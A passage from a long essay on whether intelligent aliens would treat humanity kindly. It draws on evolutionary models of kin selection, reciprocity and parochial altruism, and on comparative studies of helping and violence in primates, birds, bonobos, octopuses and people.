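Now suppose one of them cheats, and the other plays tit-for-tat, which means helping at first and then copying whatever the partner did last time. The cheat gains b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better policy if

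w > c/b.

Suppose giving help lowers an individual's fitness by 1 and receiving it raises fitness by 5. If individuals stop helping a partner who cheats, cooperation is the better strategy only when w, the probability after each meeting that the two will meet again, is above 0.2. When w is 0.9, two cooperators can expect ten meetings and a gain of 40 each, while a cheat gains 5 from the first meeting and nothing afterward. When w is 0.1, cooperators can expect a gain of only about 4.4 each, so cheating is better.

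Under tit-for-tat, one accidental refusal can start a long feud. Nowak describes a more forgiving version that has a 1 − c/b chance of helping a partner who has just cheated, or four in five with these numbers. He also describes how reputation can sustain helping when strangers reward those they know to be generous, but only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b. If individuals deal only with a few neighbours, helpers can survive in clusters, provided b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours.

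### The same rules at 50 light years

Now suppose that we need help and the possible helper is a civilisation 50 light years away. We have no common ancestor, so r is zero, and rb is zero however large b is. Kin selection could not favour helping humans even if one alien could save everyone on Earth by giving up a single offspring. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), Keith Cooper, who wrote a book on the assumptions behind SETI, allows an exception if life somehow spread between the stars and made us distant relations. That would make little difference, because kin selection does not favour helping relations as distant as wheat is from humans.

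Reciprocity has better prospects. A message and its reply take a century, so w is roughly the chance that both civilisations will still exist and be interested by then. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that one of them collapses or gives up, w is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. That is enough for reciprocity if the recipient gains five times what the helper loses, but not if it gains only twice as much. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, w drops to about 0.13 and reciprocity fails in both cases. If it is one in 10,000, w is about 0.99 and the condition is easy to meet.

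Cooper doubts that reciprocity suits interstellar distances, because a civilisation might wait centuries or millennia for a return that never comes. He may be too pessimistic about civilisations that last, but the partners would also have to be patient. If a civilisation values a benefit 3 per cent less for each year of waiting, a benefit a century away is worth only about 5 per cent of an immediate one, and help would have to be worth about 21 times what the donor gives up. A human donor would die before any return arrived, so the partners would have to be institutions, or creatures that live much longer than we do. A feud that began with a misread message could also last for centuries, because each attempt to end it would take fifty years to arrive.

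Reciprocity also requires each side to have help to offer that is worth more to the recipient than what the giver gives up. A civilisation a million years ahead of us may want nothing we can make. In that case b is zero for them, and no value of w is high enough to favour helping us. Reputation might give them another reason to help if other civilisations were watching and cared how they treated us, but news of their conduct would take decades or centuries to reach those civilisations.

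Unrelated partners have sometimes formed much closer bonds. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes how the complex cells that make up animals and plants arose when one simple cell engulfed another, unrelated one, and their descendants became a single organism. Each partner's reproduction came to depend on the other's, which gave them a shared interest in cooperating. Two civilisations 50 light years apart lack this dependence, because each can flourish whether or not the other survives.

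These calculations show what selection would favour, but creatures often do things that selection never favoured. No animal's ancestors traded across interstellar space, so aliens who did so would be acting on calculation, or on feelings that evolved for dealing with neighbours. Such feelings can extend to other species. Brin points out that people now rush to rescue stranded whales, whereas for most of history they would have rushed to eat them. He attributes the change to education and having enough food. Aliens might be kind to us for similar reasons.

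If aliens are unrelated to us (r = 0) and we have nothing to offer them, kin selection and reciprocity lead us to expect indifference rather than hostility. To explain how hostility could evolve, we need to look at how groups compete.

### Self-sacrifice and war

Selection can act on groups as well as individuals. Within a group, cheats outbreed helpers, but a group of helpers may grow faster than a group of cheats, or defeat it in a fight. Darwin thought war might have strengthened loyalty in this way. If so, the same process might also have made our ancestors dangerous to outsiders.

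This combination is parochial altruism, self-sacrifice for one's own group joined with hostility to outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how it could have evolved when both halves leave the individual worse off. The altruist gives things away, while the parochial individual misses out on trade with other groups and may die fighting them. Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups on a computer, each with 26 members of the same generation, and chose the numbers to resemble the conditions in which early human foragers lived. Each individual inherits two traits, one making it altruistic or not and the other making it parochial or tolerant, so there are four types.

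In the simulation Choi and Bowles describe in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), everyone starts out tolerant and non-altruistic, so altruism and hostility can appear only by mutation. In each generation, every group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other. If both groups are 90 per cent tolerant, 81 per cent of their meetings are peaceful, and if both are 50 per cent tolerant, only 25 per cent are. At a peaceful meeting, the tolerant members of each group benefit from dealing with the tolerant members of the other.

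A hostile meeting may lead to war, in which only the parochial altruists fight. Suppose they make up 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. The chance of war equals the difference, 20 per cent, because evenly matched groups tend to avoid a costly fight. If war breaks out, the stronger group has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Either way, each fighter has a 14 per cent chance of dying. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' offspring replace the dead.

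Altruists also contribute to their own group in peacetime. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. Its own share is less than 0.001, so it would do better to contribute nothing. Members then reproduce in proportion to what they have gained, and a quarter of each group migrates. This cycle repeats for 50,000 generations.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, about 85 per cent of individuals were altruistic and about 85 per cent were parochial. In the second, both figures were about 15 per cent. Near the first state, two thirds of individuals were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. Near the second, 4 per cent were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. The population rarely switched between the two states, but a switch could take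 fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Neither altruism nor parochialism could have survived alone. Almost any parochial altruist would have left more offspring by switching to another type, even allowing for the greater risk of its group being defeated. The type persisted because groups with many parochial altruists mostly fought and beat groups with few, so most of the benefit of a parochial altruist's fighting went to others of the same type. The death rate this required was not implausible. In the warlike condition, 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of an estimate for early humans based on archaeology and studies of recent foragers.

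In the simulation, the populations that got on well with outsiders did so because they benefited from it, and their members rarely made sacrifices for one another. The populations that went to war were those whose members would die for one another. If we observed aliens like these from a distance and judged each group only by how its members treated each other, we would probably mistake the warlike groups for the peaceful ones.

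But the simulation does not prove that altruism within a group requires hostility toward outsiders. Choi and Bowles assume that tolerant altruists never fight, even when another group attacks them. We can imagine a species whose members welcome strangers but defend themselves against raiders, but it could not evolve in the simulation because the program left out that combination. War also became rarer when Choi and Bowles made the groups larger or increased migration between them, since both changes made the groups more alike. An alien species that had always lived as one mixed population would lack the rival groups required for altruism and hostility to evolve together in this way.

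They have no evidence that genes for this kind of parochialism or altruism exist in humans. From the simulation, they claim only that a warlike predisposition, if there is one, could have evolved together with altruism and war. They add that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override human parochialism. The same might be true of aliens.

### The argument from technology

In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, the anthropologist Barkow thinks that any species we could communicate with must be social and cooperative. He reasons that we could hear only from a species with advanced technology. No individual could work out how to build a radio telescope from scratch, so the species must have accumulated knowledge over many generations. That requires culture, a shared pool of information that members pass on to one another and to their young. A solitary species is therefore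 very unlikely to build such a telescope, however clever its members are, and Barkow doubts that it would want to talk to anyone.

This is a good argument, but it has exceptions. A solitary creature that lived for 50,000 years might learn a great deal by itself. Cooperation also need not be friendly, or even voluntary. The Romans ran some of their silver mines with slave labour, and an alien empire might build its telescopes the same way.

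Even willing cooperation is weak evidence of how a species treats outsiders. In the Manhattan Project, many thousands of people worked together to build the first atomic bombs, which the United States dropped on two Japanese cities. An alien judging the builders only by their technology could correctly infer that they were highly cooperative, but would be badly wrong to conclude that they were harmless.

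*The Science of Aliens, Part I*, an astrobiologist's article in Air & Space, tries to extend the argument to outsiders. Chimpanzees and gorillas live in societies marked by male competition and intimidation. In *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a human ancestor from more than four million years ago, females supposedly chose their own partners. According to the article, this reduced aggression, which made groups more tolerant of outsiders and readier to accept new tools. If tolerant groups generally learn faster, the most technologically advanced species might also tend to be tolerant. But courtship leaves little trace in bones, so the example is weak evidence for a rule about life on other planets. Also, if groups tolerate strangers because they bring useful tools, that tolerance would not protect strangers who have nothing to offer.

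### Predators and prey

The astrobiologist also expects intelligent aliens to have evolved from predators, because intelligence is more useful for hunting than for grazing. But grazing animals such as antelope have to outwit their predators, and elephants are highly intelligent even though they don't hunt. Living in a group is probably a more important cause of high intelligence than either hunting or escaping, since a social animal has to keep track of companions about as clever as it is.

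Wolves show how predation and social life might combine. They are aggressive hunters, but a pack whose members constantly fought each other would catch very little. A species descended from such animals would probably restrain aggression within the group and help its members generously. It would not show this restraint towards prey, and might show little towards rival packs.

An intelligent species descended from prey animals might not be gentler than one descended from predators. Many herd animals protect their own. In *Descent of Man*, Darwin describes how bull bison drive the cows and calves into the middle of the herd and defend the outside. If such a species became intelligent, it might regard every stranger as a possible predator and want us gone, even though it had no wish to eat us.

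Barkow thinks early humans probably culled one another, with rival bands killing those who cooperated badly or learned slowly, and that this helped make us both clever and ethnocentric. Aliens with a similar past would tend to be ethnocentric too, so he advises stressing our friendliness. He also considers a worse case, in which the aliens' ancestors competed with another intelligent species and each killed off the less capable members of the other. The survivors might have evolved an automatic hostility to any intelligent species but their own. Barkow calls such creatures "obligate xenophobes", who would think peace with aliens insane and might search the sky for enemies. He concludes that humanity should keep quiet, and that if we must transmit, abstract art would be the safest thing to send.

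Barkow also describes how intelligence could evolve through sexual selection. If clever, skilled and cooperative individuals are more attractive as mates, their traits will spread without anyone being killed. He thinks sexual selection and predation both contributed to human intelligence, and we cannot know how they combined on other planets. The xenophobic aliens he describes are a coherent possibility, but he does not estimate how common they would be.

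### Bees, bears and creatures without parents

Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. He reasoned that a social animal takes pleasure in its companions and feels some sympathy for them. If it neglects a companion because it is hungry, the hunger soon passes but its social feelings last, and if it is clever enough to remember what it did, it will feel something like remorse. Once it acquires language, the others can tell it how they expect it to behave. Habit then strengthens all of this.

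Darwin's hive bees show that conscience need not have the content we would expect. He imagined sisters who thought it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers who would try to kill their fertile daughters, while nobody thought of interfering. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would "aspire to a milder solution". He assumed, as the hopeful view of aliens does, that greater intelligence would bring greater kindness. Darwin answered that many human societies had responded to population pressure by killing baby girls, so he doubted that intelligence would make the bees any milder. He had a point, although most people now condemn infanticide, which gives Sidgwick some support.

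Darwin also wrote that social feelings, which he saw as the basis of conscience, do not extend to every individual of the same species, but "only to those of the same association". If his theory is right, intelligent social aliens would almost certainly have a morality, but it might not extend to us.

Brin has asked what morality would look like if lions, bears or solitary, suspicious tigers had become intelligent instead of apes. Male bears often kill cubs. Intelligent bears might preach against this as a sin, or write great literature praising its beauty. Brin thinks humans have done much the same with some of their own violent customs, such as the religious rites of the Aztecs. He suspects our regard for altruism may be a quirk of our descent from gregarious, cooperative apes.

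If Barkow is right that technology requires a social species, Brin's tigers and bears are less likely than his lions to produce a civilisation. They would have to become more sociable first, and that would change their morals. But lions already live in groups, and their males kill cubs when they take over a pride. Barkow's argument therefore doesn't rule out aliens that cooperate closely and still have habits we would find horrifying.

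Barkow also imagines a species whose young hatch independently, as frogs do, and join society only later. Nobody knows whose children are whose, so nobody can leave wealth or rank to their own, and hereditary classes never develop. Parental love, which Darwin counted among the social instincts from which morality grows, might never develop either. Such creatures might be unusually fair, because they have no families to favour, or unusually cold, and evolutionary theory gives no strong reason to prefer either guess.

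In *Writing a Social Insect Civilization* (2025), Michael Chorost describes his novel about intelligent insect colonies that use parasitised mammals as hands. The colonies' grammar requires them to specify whether they are addressing a whole being or part of one, but a human looks to them like a part and talks like a whole. When human visitors fail to explain what a single human is, the colony attacks. Although fictional, the story shows how a species could have strict rules about harming others and still not recognise humans as among those others.

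### Whether survival selects for peace

Sagan's argument that only peaceful civilisations last avoids most of these difficulties, because it doesn't depend on whether the aliens descend from apes or bears. The argument is partly right. If a civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each century, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, so surviving that long is only weak evidence of a lower risk. But its chance of lasting a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, so a civilisation that old has almost certainly reduced its risk far below 1 per cent a century.

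But a civilisation could have achieved internal peace in several ways. Cooper points out in Centauri Dreams that a xenophobic civilisation could be at peace with itself and malevolent towards life elsewhere, and that a dictatorship could keep the peace by leaving nobody free. One faction might also have ended conflict by exterminating all the others.

Even if most warlike civilisations destroy themselves, the survivors may not be mostly gentle. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have just invented weapons capable of destroying them. Of these, 600 remain divided and warlike, and each has a 1 per cent chance of lasting. Another 200 learn to live peacefully with everyone, and in the remaining 200, one faction conquers or kills its rivals. Each of these 400 has a 50 per cent chance of lasting. The survivors will then include about 6 warlike civilisations, 100 gentle ones and 100 run by conquerors. Nearly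 all the warlike civilisations are gone, but a survivor is still as likely to be run by conquerors as to be gentle. The numbers are invented, but the ratio of gentle civilisations to those run by conquerors will change only if one kind is better at surviving than the other.

Sagan's defenders can reasonably reply that nuclear rivals are outsiders to one another, so a species that avoids nuclear war by compromise has learned to restrain itself towards outsiders as well as friends. It may have built institutions for settling disputes and come to distrust anyone who proposes a quick victory. These habits could well carry over to its treatment of aliens, in which case it would be gentle towards us too.

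How they would treat us depends largely on why they compromised. If each side held back because the other could retaliate, they learned to be careful with equals, and we would not be their equals. If they came to care about their former enemies, we have more reason for hope. We can't tell from survival alone which of these happened, or whether they compromised at all. Survival is therefore good evidence of order within an old civilisation, weak evidence of restraint towards outsiders, and no evidence against a history of successful extermination.

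### Artificial successors

All these arguments are about creatures that evolved, but the historian of astronomy Steven Dick argued in 2003 that the minds we are most likely to encounter may be artificial. Culture and technology change much faster than bodies, and he expected any civilisation that could improve its own intelligence to do so. Over thousands or millions of years, machines might replace its biological members. Dick called the result a postbiological universe. Any civilisation we hear from has probably had technology for much longer than we have, so we may be dealing with machines that have replaced the species that first built them.

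Kin selection could produce very strong altruism among such successors. If machines make exact copies of themselves, r between the copies is 1, and selection favours any sacrifice that helps another copy more than it harms the machine making it. The copies could be more altruistic towards one another than ants are, but r between them and us would still be zero.

Reciprocity over long distances would also be easier for machines, since one that expects to run for a million years may not mind waiting a century for an answer. Helping might also take very little effort. If it used resources worth one thousandth of what a machine civilisation could hope to gain in return, a chance of further exchange slightly better than one in a thousand would make it worthwhile. Lupisella (2014), in *Caring Capacity and Cosmocultural Evolution*, proposes that altruism can grow beyond biological self-interest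 as caring requires less sacrifice, helped by a culture that values the universe and every being in it. This would remove one obstacle to kindness, but a civilisation with that much power might find it just as easy to push us out of the way.

Lupisella thinks his model might apply to a collective machine intelligence that had evolved by natural selection, but only marginally to a single being that had never gone through a social phase. Barkow's argument has a similar limit, because it shows only that the species which first developed the technology was probably cooperative, and its successors may not have inherited the trait. The argument from survival is even less reassuring about machines, because they might have lasted so long by getting rid of their makers.

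Cooper asks what role "evolutionary hangovers" would play in a postbiological species. The answer probably depends on whether the machines still compete. If they copy themselves with small changes and compete for energy or materials, natural selection starts again, and rival groups of machines could evolve parochial altruism just as groups of animals can. If one machine controls everything, natural selection stops. Its treatment of us would then depend on the goals its makers gave it and whether it kept those goals.

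## Intelligence and helping in other animals

If more intelligent species tend to be more helpful, we should see this pattern among animals on Earth. For a long time biologists couldn't check, because they tested different species in different ways. A species could look generous in one experiment and selfish in the next, and biologists couldn't tell whether the animals or the tests caused the difference.

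In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) gave 15 primate species the same task. They put a board with a food bowl on sloping rails outside the animals' cage. An animal could pull the board within reach by a handle, but the board slid away as soon as the animal let go. The bowl was more than two arm's lengths from the handle, so the animal that pulled could never get the food. Another member of the group could take it, but only while the first animal held on.

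Each animal first learned to pull food in for itself. The group then had five test sessions of 70 trials each, alternating with five sessions in which the bowl was empty. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which an animal delivered food. To exclude animals that pulled regardless of food, the score counted only deliveries by those that pulled more often when there was food to deliver.

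The 24 groups included lemurs, monkeys, gibbons, 29 chimpanzees, and 21 children from kindergartens in Zurich, who were tested without their teachers in the room. Lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last session, while the lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in their last two.

### Shared childcare against brain size

Burkart and colleagues then asked what distinguished the helpful species. They compared several explanations, including brain size, tolerance at feeding time, cooperative hunting and the amount of care that infants receive from anyone other than their mother. Shared infant care won easily. The comparison used the AICc, a measure of how well a model fits the data with a penalty for complexity, on which lower scores are better. Without the children, brain size scored 19.9 points worse than shared care.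 A gap of Δ points means that the data support the better model

e^(Δ/2)

times as strongly, which here is about 21,000 times. When they added the children, the gap grew to 29.3 points.

Among the non-human species, those with bigger brains tended to help less, contrary to the hopeful view. This relationship was weak, and it disappeared once the analysis accounted for shared care. The children were about as helpful as one would predict for a primate whose infants get so much care from others.

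The result is less secure than the figure of 21,000 makes it look, because the comparison covers only 15 species. According to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021), 11 of them were represented by a single group, and groups of the same species can differ. In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) found that among 49 common marmosets, groups with more female helpers were less generous.

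It seems clear that an animal doesn't need to be clever to be helpful. A marmoset's brain weighs about 8 grams, compared with nearly 400 for a chimpanzee's. Yet *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive marmosets may share up to 80 per cent of the food they obtain in sharing tests.

Burkart and colleagues suggest that in our own ancestors, helpfulness came before human-level intelligence. In their account, shared childcare gave an already clever ape a motive to help, and the combination led to teaching, language and culture. If so, a species that builds technology may well be helpful, though not for the reason the hopeful view gives. They think this motive may have spread from relatives to everyone in the group, but that would still leave outsiders unprotected. Their experiment supports the link between childcare and helping, but it can't show which came first.

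### Grey parrots and ravens

Birds are a useful second sample because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 300 million years ago. Parrots and corvids (the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies) have brains densely packed with neurons and do well on many tests of intelligence. If intelligence led to helping, both groups should help others.

In *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (2015), Massen, Lambert and colleagues trained eight young ravens to swap bottle tops for dog food. They then gave a raven ten bottle tops in a compartment where it could not trade them, next to a partner that could. Over four sessions each, the ravens passed over 16 of 320 bottle tops, and one bird, Paul, passed ten of those. They pushed through almost as many, 13, when the next compartment was empty, so there was little sign that they meant to help. When they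 could trade for themselves, they used nearly every bottle top.

African grey parrots did much better in a similar test with metal rings and walnuts. Gizmodo reported that seven of the eight birds gave their partner at least one ring. Désirée Brucks, who led the experiment, writes in The Conversation that the parrots passed fewer rings when the partner was absent or could not trade them. Blue-headed macaws, another parrot species, passed very few.

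Unlike the ravens, the parrots swapped roles after each trial, and those that had received more help gave more. Massen and colleagues never let two ravens swap roles because they wanted to exclude repayment. In a companion experiment described in Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food* (2020), grey parrots could choose a token that fed only themselves or one that fed a neighbour too. They chose at random until they began taking turns with the neighbour, then quickly learned to pick the generous token. The grey parrots may therefore have been good at reciprocity rather than unusually selfless. But the macaws had the same chance of repayment and still gave little, so the chance of repayment can't be the whole explanation.

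The contrast became less convincing when researchers gave both kinds of bird a version of the primate task. A bird that landed on one perch tipped a seesaw, which brought food within reach of a second perch but not its own. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2020) tested 72 birds of eight species. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (Brucks, Dam and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 parrots of four species. The table shows how often a bird received food, as a share of trials in the last two sessions. Horn and colleagues counted only deliveries by birds that landed more often when they could feed another bird.

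| Species | Birds per group | Helpers share care of young | Food delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | 5; 4 | Yes | 98%; 64% | Horn and colleagues |
| Carrion crow | 6 | Yes | 57% | Horn and colleagues |
| New Caledonian crow | 3; 2 | Probably not | 70%; 0% | Horn and colleagues |
| Eurasian jackdaw | 14 | No | 33% | Horn and colleagues |
| Common raven | 9 | No | 21% | Horn and colleagues |
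| Large-billed crow | 9 | No | 16% | Horn and colleagues |
| Rook | 12 | No | 2% | Horn and colleagues |
| Siberian jay | 5; 3 | No | 0%; 0% | Horn and colleagues |
| Eclectus parrot | 5 | Yes | 98% | Brucks and colleagues |
| Blue-headed macaw | 7 | No | 94.3% | Brucks and colleagues |
| Galah | 12 | No | 78.3% | Brucks and colleagues |
| African grey parrot | 8 | No | 25% | Brucks and colleagues |

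In this task the grey parrots did about as well as ravens, and the supposedly selfish macaws delivered food almost every time. When Brucks and colleagues repeated the test some weeks later, the grey parrots' score rose from 25 to 82.5 per cent. Corvids are just as inconsistent. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports the results of a task in which the birds could pass tokens. Both species did well on the seesaw. Of two groups of New Caledonian crows, a species famous for making tools, one delivered food in 70 per cent of trials and the other in none.

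Many of the deliveries may not have been intentional. Only 12 of the 72 corvids landed more often in the real test than in both control conditions, one with no food and one with the food blocked. Six of the 32 parrots did so, none of them grey parrots. Two galahs and two eclectus parrots had also learned that sitting on the perch brought forward the next trial in which they could feed themselves.

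The corvids and parrots that raise young with helpers were among the most generous, which agrees with the primate result. Among corvids, however, the pattern was no longer reliable when Horn and colleagues left out the jackdaws. The bird results also don't show that intelligence determines how much a species helps. Equally clever birds scored anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, and a single species could score high or low depending on the task.

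### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated less than two million years ago and have brains of similar size, so differences in their behaviour probably owe little to intelligence. They differ most clearly in how they treat other groups. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* notes that when bonobo groups meet, they often merge and look for food together. *Food Sharing across Borders* (Fruth and Hohmann, 2018) reported the first known case of bonobos sharing meat with members of another community. In experiments described in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups* (Tan, Ariely and Hare, 2017), bonobos helped a stranger get food even when the stranger didn't ask.

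For *Cooperation across Social Borders in Bonobos* (2023), Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed 31 adults in two wild groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for two years. Unrelated members of the two groups groomed one another, shared food and took the same side in disputes. The bonobos that cooperated most within their own group were also the most likely to cooperate with the other group, which is the opposite of what parochial altruism would lead us to expect.

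The two species differ less clearly in how they treat members of their own group. In *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, Nolte and Call (2021) gave one ape a tool that its partner needed. In every pair of female bonobos, the ape with the tool sometimes handed it over for nothing in return. The only chimpanzee to do so was a mother, who helped her daughter twice. But Brucks and colleagues cite a result of only 2 per cent for bonobos in the group task. *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?* compared 53 pairs of chimpanzees with nine pairs of bonobos. The bonobos cooperated more often when the food lay in one pile that either partner could seize. Two of the nine bonobo pairs shared such food at least once, compared with four of the 53 chimpanzee pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206).

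Bonobos are not reliably gentle either. In 2024, Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported that 12 wild male bonobos were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups, and found no overall difference between the species. Their estimate, converted from a logarithmic scale, puts the bonobo rate about 8 per cent higher, but the uncertainty runs from about half the chimpanzee rate to more than twice it. Groups differed widely, and bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive. The species did differ in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees attacked females more than male bonobos did, and female bonobos attacked males more than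 female chimpanzees did.

### Killing one's own kind

Those counts cover threats, charges, slaps and bites. Zoo apes have no neighbouring groups to fight, so studying them can't reveal the most serious violence. For *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies than Human Impacts* (2014), Michael Wilson and colleagues collected records from 18 wild chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees. Observers saw 58 of these and inferred or suspected the rest. About two thirds were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. The researchers found one suspected killing by bonobos.

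Observers had watched the chimpanzees for 426 years in total and the bonobos for 92. If bonobos killed at the same rate as chimpanzees, observers should have recorded about 33 cases in that time, so the difference is probably real even though some killings were only suspected. Killing was more common where chimpanzees lived at higher densities and had more males, and it was not related to how much people had disturbed them. Two equally intelligent apes can therefore have a similar number of minor fights within their own groups and still differ enormously in how dangerous they are to strangers.

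José María Gómez and colleagues (2016), in *The Phylogenetic Roots of Human Lethal Violence*, compiled records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share caused by members of the same species, including infanticide. The average was about 0.3 per cent. They used the mammal family tree to estimate a rate of 2.3 per cent for the ancestor of all primates and about 2 per cent for humans when our species arose. Rates were higher in species that were social and territorial.

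Primates are cleverer than most mammals and seem to kill one another more, but Gómez and colleagues did not test whether intelligence causes this killing. They found hardly any of it among whales, which are also intelligent, though deaths at sea are hard to observe. Meerkats, small African mongooses, had one of the highest rates of killing one another, at nearly one death in five. They are cooperative breeders, whose helpers guard and feed pups that aren't their own. Shared childcare doesn't rule out killing, since the dominant female often kills her subordinates' pups. Horn and colleagues list meerkats among the species that showed no helpfulness in an earlier experiment.

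### The octopus

The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, several times as many as a mouse or rat. Octopuses can open jars and solve simple puzzles, and some carry coconut shells around to hide in. They live mostly alone for a year or two. The mother guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch, so the young grow up without care or teaching. Some octopuses eat smaller members of their own species. An animal can therefore become quite intelligent while having almost no social life and rarely helping others, beyond a mother's care for her eggs.

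Octopuses do not always live alone. At a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, they live close together, and Peter Godfrey-Smith and colleagues (2022) filmed them throwing shells and silt, some of which hit their neighbours. Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues (2024) recorded 13 hunts in which day octopuses worked alongside reef fish. The fish found places worth searching and the octopus flushed out prey. The octopus also punched some of the fish, especially groupers that waited for food without searching. This cooperation with another species benefits the octopus directly, so it gives no reason to expect octopuses to help when they have nothing to gain.

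An octopus does not come close to building a radio telescope, so it doesn't refute Barkow's argument that technology requires a social species.

### How much the sample can tell us

Related species are not independent evidence. If three kinds of tamarin and marmoset all help, they may have inherited the habit from one ancestor, in which case it should count only once. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* notes that, apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders in the primate experiment came from one family. Burkart and colleagues used statistics that allow for ancestry, but these cannot add independent cases. Even with the two corvids and the eclectus parrot, there are at most about five separate origins of shared care to compare. High intelligence has also evolved only a few times, so studies could easily have missed a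 modest link between intelligence and helping.

More data could help with this, because researchers have tested very few of the species that breed cooperatively. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* estimates that roughly 15 to 25 per cent of bird species and 2.5 to 3 per cent of mammals do so.

A second difficulty is that tests of intelligence suit some bodies better than others. For years elephants failed to use sticks to reach food, apparently because they can't smell properly while holding a stick in their trunk. In 2011, Preston Foerder and colleagues gave a young Asian elephant called Kandula a large cube, and he rolled it under the food and stood on it to reach it. Comparing brain sizes avoids this problem but underestimates parrots and crows, whose small brains contain many neurons. Tests of helping have similar flaws. Massen's ravens buried about half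 their tokens in the sand, as ravens do with food, so an instinct to hoard may have hidden some willingness to share.

The experiments also measured help that took little effort, usually a few seconds spent feeding a familiar companion. Except in the work on bonobos, hardly any of the animals had a chance to help a stranger, and none had to decide how to treat a weaker species whose land it wanted.

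No other living species has built a technological civilisation. The largest ape brains are less than half the size of human brains, and no living primate has a brain size in between. Humans fit the primate pattern for shared childcare, but they are the only example at their level of intelligence, and there are no examples above it.

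## Tests of intelligence and cooperation in people and language models

Comparing species leaves us with only one example of human-level intelligence. But people also differ in intelligence, and psychologists and economists have often tested whether more intelligent people treat others better. The results depend on what they measure. Some have measured giving with no return, such as donating to charity. Others have measured malevolent traits such as callousness, or cooperation in which both partners benefit if each can resist cheating. Giving with no return is the most relevant to aliens, because an advanced civilisation may have nothing to gain from us, but intelligence is more clearly linked to mutually beneficial cooperation.

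### Giving with nothing in return

*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) compared official records of cognitive ability, charitable giving, voting and car ownership for 1.2 million people in Sweden. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), a person who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence was 40 per cent more likely to donate, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. Someone one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84 per cent of the population. If 10 per cent of average scorers donated, we would expect about 14 per cent of these high scorers to donate, so most people in both groups would give nothing.

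Elinder and Erixson found that most of the relationship remained after they allowed for factors such as income and education, so clever people's higher earnings can't explain most of it. It also held within pairs of twins, so a shared upbringing can't explain it. Higher scorers were also more altruistic in a survey. The records still can't show why people gave. Donating can earn admiration, and voting and buying a green car reflect civic duty at least as much as selflessness.

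Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people how much they had given to charity in the past year and found almost no relationship with IQ. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For hours spent volunteering, it was −0.06. The sample is too small to exclude a weak link, since the true correlation for donations could easily lie anywhere between about −0.07 and 0.09. People may also misremember what they gave, and a few very large donations can hide a pattern in who gives at all. Erceg and colleagues acknowledge that other research generally suggests a positive relationship.

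Laboratory experiments often use the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, call the evidence from such experiments "far from univocal". They cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which students with higher maths scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, gave more, while students with higher college grades gave less. They also cite two earlier studies in which more able people gave less.

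Some of the disagreement may come from how much the giver has to give up. People who score high on tests of reflection tend to choose options that help someone else when they lose little or nothing by it, but they don't seem any readier to make large sacrifices. If the same were true of aliens, that would be quite good news, because a civilisation far ahead of us might be able to help us while giving up very little.

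In 2007, Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte reported that people who gave unconditionally tended to be more intelligent. They argued that generosity is a costly signal, like a peacock's tail, which intelligent people can use to show their abilities because they can expect to earn back what they give away. Later results have been too inconsistent to confirm this. Even if the theory is right, it predicts generosity only when the giver wants to impress someone, and aliens may not care about impressing us.

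The Swedish study is by far the largest of these and the hardest to dismiss, so more intelligent people probably do give more often, at least in Sweden. But the effect is modest, and Swedish society already encourages giving.

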